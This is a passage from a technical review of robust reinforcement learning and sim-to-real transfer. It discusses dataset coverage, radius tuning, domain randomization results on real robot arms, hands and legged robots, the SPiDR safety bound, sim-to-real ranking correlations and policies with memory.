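Estimation error and perturbation can make each other worse. Qiao and colleagues trained IGDF on the hopper with either all the target data or a random tenth of it. An easy morphological change lowered the score by 21.8% with all the data and by 66.9% with a tenth. They attribute the larger drop to overfitting, in which a policy trained on few records fits chance features of the dataset as well as the dynamics. They also tested three dataset sizes under several strengths of the low-value perturbation. More target data made DROCO, OTDF and IGDF more robust, and DROCO performed best at every size.

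These experiments vary the size of the dataset independently of the perturbation, but they do not vary its coverage, because a random tenth of an expert's records contains the same kinds of situation as the full set, with fewer examples of each. Qiao and colleagues also combined data from medium and expert policies, which changes the coverage, but they tested the policies trained on that data on the unperturbed robot.

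Results on RFQI's two hopper datasets hint that coverage matters. One dataset came from a policy that took random actions 30% of the time and whose training had included motors limited to 85% of their range. When trained on this dataset, RFQI did better than FQI in tests that changed the motor range. The other dataset, from D4RL, came from a partly trained policy. RFQI trained on it had no advantage under the same kind of change, although the radius was 0.5 in both cases. The datasets differ in too many ways to show that coverage was the cause. Training policies on two datasets of equal size, one with the records in which the hopper leans far forward and one without them, then running the same parameter sweep on both policies, would isolate the effect of coverage better.

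### Choosing the radius without a simulator

Panaganti and colleagues recorded two of their datasets themselves and chose which parameters to perturb. They also searched five radii for the best one, which was 0.5 for the hopper and 0.3 for HalfCheetah, whereas FQI has no radius to tune. Qiao and colleagues recorded the source data and set $\beta$ and a second parameter separately for each of 32 pairs of datasets. However, they took the three levels of kinematic and morphological change from an earlier benchmark. A good result under these conditions shows that some setting of the method suits that dataset and those changes, but it does not show that a user could have found that setting.

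Choosing the radius is harder offline than online, because comparing radii means running policies, and someone who has only a log has nowhere to run them. Records held back from training can help to estimate a policy's return under the dynamics that produced them, but they contain no information about changes that haven't happened yet. Logs from several machines of the same type, or from one machine over several years, would at least show how much the dynamics tend to vary, and the user could set the radius from that. A shared protocol makes it harder to tailor results to one method. In the RobustRLlib benchmark, which includes RFQI, RAMBO and ROMB, Chen and colleagues found that offline robust methods gained less than online ones.

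## Tests on physical robots

The tests so far used dynamics that someone had programmed or could compute, but nobody has a full description of a physical robot's dynamics. The robot's motors respond late and imprecisely, its joints wear, and its grip on an object depends on details that simulators leave out. A policy trained in simulation therefore faces perturbed dynamics as soon as it runs on a robot, even if nobody has altered the machine. A physical change also tends to affect several properties at once. Strapping a weight to a walking robot shifts its balance, strains its motors and bends its legs, while a simulated sweep may change only the mass.

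Hardware tests allow far fewer trials than simulation. Chen and colleagues covered 273 perturbation settings in RobustRLlib, but most of the studies below ran between 5 and 50 trials per policy. Five successes in five trials show with 95% confidence only that the true success rate is above 55%. The experimenter also has little control over the perturbation. They can't search for the worst case either, because training an adversary takes many failures and each one may break the robot.

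### Pushing a puck

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained policies in simulation to push a puck to a target on a table, then ran them on a real robot arm. They randomized 95 parameters at the start of each training episode, including the mass of each link of the arm (from a quarter to four times its default), the damping of each joint and the friction of the puck. They also varied the time between actions to imitate the delays of a real controller. They did little to calibrate the simulator, and the same commands moved the simulated and real arms along clearly different paths.

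The table gives the share of episodes in which the puck ended within 7 centimetres of the target. The simulated tests ran for 100 episodes, each with newly sampled physics parameters.

| Training physics | What the policy receives | Simulation | Real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized | Current state, plus a learned memory | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Randomized | Current state and the last eight steps | 87% | 70% | 20 |
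| Randomized | Current state only | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Fixed | Current state only | 51% | 0% | 10 |

The last two rows differ only in the training physics, and the gap between them on the real arm is too large to be chance. The fixed-physics policy succeeded in 51% of the simulated episodes but failed all ten trials on the arm. If it had the same success rate on the arm as in simulation, the probability of ten straight failures would be less than 0.001. For this policy, the real arm was much harder than a typical draw from the randomized simulator.

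Peng and colleagues then trained the best policy again, fixing one parameter at a time. The success rate on the arm fell from 89% to 64% with fixed link masses, 48% with fixed puck friction, 29% with a fixed time between actions, and 25% without simulated sensor noise. Sensor noise and the time between actions therefore seem to have mattered more on this robot than mass, the parameter that simulated sweeps change most often.

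They also attached a packet of chips to the bottom of the puck to change its dynamics. The bag reduced friction, and the chips altered the puck's contact with the table. The best policy succeeded 91% of the time, about as often as without the bag. Training had covered puck friction from 0.1 to 5, so the policy had probably trained with friction this low, but it had never trained with a lumpy puck.

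### Turning a block in a robot hand

OpenAI applied the same approach to a five-fingered robot hand in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018). The hand had to turn a block to one target orientation after another. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target, or reached 50 targets. Each policy had ten physical trials.

The policy trained with every randomization reached a median of 13 targets. The median was 0 for a policy trained without any randomization, and 2 for one trained with fixed physics but all the other randomizations. The researchers interleaved the trials so that wear on the hand would affect every policy. Results still varied greatly from trial to trial, and the best policy's ten scores ranged from 1 to 50.

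Randomization greatly increased the amount of training needed. The policy learned the task in about 3 years of simulated experience with fixed physics, but needed about 100 years to reach the same performance with randomized physics. Even with randomization, the policy that had a median of 50 in simulation had a median of only 13 on the real hand. Some failures happened because the edge of the object caught in a screw hole, which the simulator did not include and which randomizing masses and friction could not reproduce.

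The hand also broke often. Repairs took time and changed the system, so the researchers had to collect some of the results at different times. When a later OpenAI team ran the same policy again for *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), its average fell from 18.8 targets to 4.0 on the physical hand and from 43.4 to 33.8 in simulation. The team suspected that both the hand and the simulation had changed.

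The 2019 team replaced hand-chosen ranges with automatic domain randomization (ADR), which starts from a single simulated environment and widens the ranges as the policy improves. The table compares the average number of targets reached over 500 simulated trials and 10 physical trials, again with the block.

| Policy | Simulation | Real hand |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 policy, run again | 33.8 | 4.0 |
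| New policy, hand-chosen ranges | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| ADR, small ranges | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| ADR, medium ranges | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| ADR, large ranges | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| ADR, very large ranges | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| ADR, largest ranges | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The new policy with hand-chosen ranges and the policy with large ADR ranges trained for the same time, almost 14 days, with the same settings. The ADR policy scored slightly lower in simulation but almost five times as high on the real hand. The two policies with the widest ranges also had longer and larger training runs, so the wider ranges alone may not explain their scores.

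The best ADR policy for the Rubik's cube completed a full scramble, which is as hard as solving the cube, in 2 of 10 physical trials, and at least half of the scramble in 6. The team also put a rubber glove on the hand, which changed its friction and shape, and tied fingers together with straps. The policy had not trained with either change but still managed several rotations and flips of the cube, though the team did not count successes.

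### Keeping a real robot within safety limits

Because it averages, domain randomization can accept a behaviour that is safe in most simulated versions of a robot and dangerous in a few. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, added a safety limit and a penalty for uncertain physics. Each step has a cost as well as a reward, and the expected total cost must stay below a limit. The method rests on a bound for the cost $C$ on the real robot:

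$$C_{P^{\star}}(\pi) \le \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[C_{P_{\xi}}(\pi)\big] + \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}\big[W(P_{\xi}, P^{\star})\big]$$

Here $P^{\star}$ is the real kernel, and $P_{\xi}$ is a simulator with randomly drawn parameters $\xi$. $W$ is the Wasserstein distance between their next-state distributions, averaged over the states and actions the policy visits in simulation. $L$ measures how quickly expected future cost changes between nearby states. A policy that keeps the whole right side below the limit is safe on the real robot.

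Computing that distance requires data from the robot, so SPiDR uses the disagreement among simulators instead. At each training step, $n$ randomized simulators predict the next state from the same state and action. SPiDR sums the variances of their predictions over all state coordinates, multiplies the sum by a weight $\lambda$, and adds the result to the cost. A standard algorithm for constrained problems then trains the policy.

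Suppose three simulated versions of a car predict that full throttle will move it 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 metres, while light throttle will move it 0.50, 0.52 and 0.54 metres. The variances are 0.027 and 0.00027. Multiplied by $\lambda = 45$, they add 1.2 to the cost of full throttle and 0.012 to the cost of light throttle, so the policy learns to use full throttle sparingly even if no simulated car crashes.

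Simulators that all leave out the same effect can make matching predictions that are wrong. The proof limits this problem by assuming that the real dynamics are close to the average of the simulators and that the simulators' predictions always differ at least a little. Even then, the bound contains a term for the remaining mismatch, and adding simulators doesn't reduce it. In one simulated test, As and colleagues trained on a car model without tyre forces and tested on one with them. Of the methods they compared, only SPiDR stayed within the limit.

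The physical tests used a remote-controlled race car, with five trials, and a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, with ten trials per policy. The car's cost rose when it hit obstacles or left its area. The Go1's cost rose by 1 at every step when any joint was too close to the end of its range. SPiDR kept the cost within the limit on both robots. Domain randomization met the limits in simulation but exceeded them by a wide margin on the real robots. On the car, it also earned less reward because it often overshot the target. On the Go1, the two methods lost about the same amount of reward between simulation and reality.

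A stricter cost limit is a simpler way to add caution, but it worked less well than the penalty. When As and colleagues trained the car with a stricter limit instead, its real-world cost fell but stayed too high, even with a limit of zero. The zero limit was hard for the training algorithm to meet at all.

As and colleagues also tested RAMU on the walking robot. RAMU is an existing robust training method that uses one nominal simulator and makes its value estimates pessimistic. The robot followed the commands in 12% of trials with RAMU and fell in the rest, whereas it completed every trial without falling with SPiDR. As and colleagues suspect that RAMU also needed randomized physics. They ran RAMU with its default settings but chose SPiDR's $\lambda$ partly on the real robots, starting high and lowering it until the measured cost approached the limit. This tuning gave SPiDR an advantage,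 although they report that a large enough first value was already safe.

### Heavy loads and slippery floors

Two studies from 2026 tested legged robots under larger deliberate changes. In *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026), a robot carried an extra 15 kilograms or walked on an oiled plastic sheet. A policy trained with domain randomization around the nominal physics failed all five trials in each condition. Under the load, the robot's body sagged and its steps became irregular.

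The researchers then collected about 30 minutes of real data per task, using 20 different policies. They used the data to correct a learned model of the dynamics and trained the policy further in that model. The adapted policy succeeded in 4 of 5 trials with the load and all 5 on the oil. The robot was therefore physically able to do both tasks, and the original policy had caused the earlier failures. But the adapted policy had learned from the test conditions, so its success isn't evidence that a frozen policy generalises.

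*HORIZON* (2026) tested its policy on a Unitree Go2 without updating it on the hardware. The robot had its front or hind knees locked, its lower legs lengthened by 15 centimetres, or an iron ball of 3 or 5 kilograms attached. Some tests combined a load with the longer legs. A run counted as a success only if the robot kept its balance and continued to walk as commanded without support. The baseline, trained with a narrow range of physics, could barely balance with the 3-kilogram ball, and heavier or combined loads destabilised it further.

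HORIZON uses a training curriculum, and neither study's method trains against an adversary. Both studies' baselines had narrow training ranges, so the results show that narrow randomization is not enough for large changes, but not whether a worst-case method would do better than wide randomization. Running RARL on the same robot with the same iron balls would begin to test this.

### Does simulation predict the ranking?

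A simulated test is useful even if every policy does worse on hardware, as long as it picks the one that works best there. The Spearman correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. It is 0.75 between the simulated and hardware rankings of the seven policies in the OpenAI table. Most of the disagreement comes from the new policy with hand-chosen ranges, whose simulated score was a poor guide to the real hand: it ranked third in simulation and sixth on hardware. The simulated test drew its physics from the ranges that policy had trained on, while most of the other policies had trained on different ranges.

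The simulated test was also capped at 50 targets. The two best ADR policies differed by 1.7 targets in simulation and by 16 on the physical hand.

Peng and colleagues' four policies ranked in the same order in simulation and on the physical arm. This agreement is weaker than it looks, because the three randomized policies scored close together in simulation and two of them almost tied on the arm. The physical trials also allowed 200 control steps instead of the usual 100, which may have hidden part of the drop in performance on the arm.

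*Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (2025) estimates each policy's worst-case performance in simulation and compares the resulting ranking with the ranking on a real robot, both with and without disturbances. The paper presents this estimate as an effective predictor of real performance. The simulator did not contain the exact objects or terrain of the physical tests, so the agreement can't come from simulating the exact test course.

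Tests of general-purpose manipulation policies have found higher correlations, but mostly for ordinary performance. *RoboLab* (2026) reports a Spearman correlation of 1.00 between its simulated success rates and a real-world ranking, but it covers only four policies, and a random ordering would match that ranking one time in 24. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.98 for picking up objects, based on 752 real tasks, but neither result concerns changed dynamics.

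*AnyRank* (2026) compares policies in both nominal and unfamiliar settings and finds much less consistency. Its six correlations between simulated and real performance range from −0.55 to 0.997. Each policy had 50 physical trials per task, which was too few to tell two of the policies apart even on the task with the highest correlation. With that many trials and success rates near 50%, the difference between two policies' measured rates has a standard error of 10 percentage points.

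One could test the sweeps directly by adding the same weights, in the same increments, to a simulated robot and a real one, and running the same frozen policies on both. Peng and colleagues, the two OpenAI teams, and As and colleagues did not do this, so their experiments don't show whether the advantage of adversarial training in simulated mass and friction sweeps carries over to a real robot.

### Policies with memory

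The best policies for the puck and the hand used an LSTM, a type of neural network that carries an internal state from one step to the next, so they could adapt during a trial even though their weights were fixed. After five seconds of simulated handling, the internal state of the 2018 hand policy was enough to predict, in 80% of cases, whether the block was larger or smaller than average. Policies with and without memory learned the task equally well when the physics was fixed, but those with memory did better when it varied, which suggests that they used memory to identify the dynamics.

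The evidence from physical robots that memory helps is less certain. On the arm, the LSTM succeeded in 25 of 28 trials and the policy without memory in 8 of 12. If memory made no difference, a gap at least this large in the LSTM's favour would still arise about one time in ten. On the hand, the LSTM reached a median of 13 targets, and two versions without memory in the policy reached medians of 3.5 and 3. But the researchers tested them at different times, and later changes to the system lowered the same LSTM policy's median from 13 to 2.

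The 2019 team tested adaptation more directly, though only in simulation, with 10,000 trials of flipping the Rubik's cube. Later flips took about 4 seconds, roughly 1.6 seconds less than the first. When the team erased the policy's internal state partway through, the next flip was slow again. When they kept the internal state but changed the physics, the policy also slowed down, and it failed more often than after the erasure. It was probably still acting on its estimate of the old physics. Memory can therefore hurt performance just after a sudden change, such as when a robot steps from carpet onto ice.

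When a random joint was broken partway through a trial, failures jumped and then gradually declined. The policy did not fully recover to the level it reached in trials where the joint was broken from the start.

A policy that identifies the dynamics doesn't need one behaviour that works for the whole uncertainty set, so its success on hardware is weak evidence about worst-case training without memory. SPiDR is better evidence, because As and colleagues formulate it for policies that depend only on the current state. If a robot's policy has memory, an experimenter could erase its internal state every second during some physical trials. If the robot's success rate with the puck then fell to that of a memoryless policy, its robustness would come mainly from adaptation.
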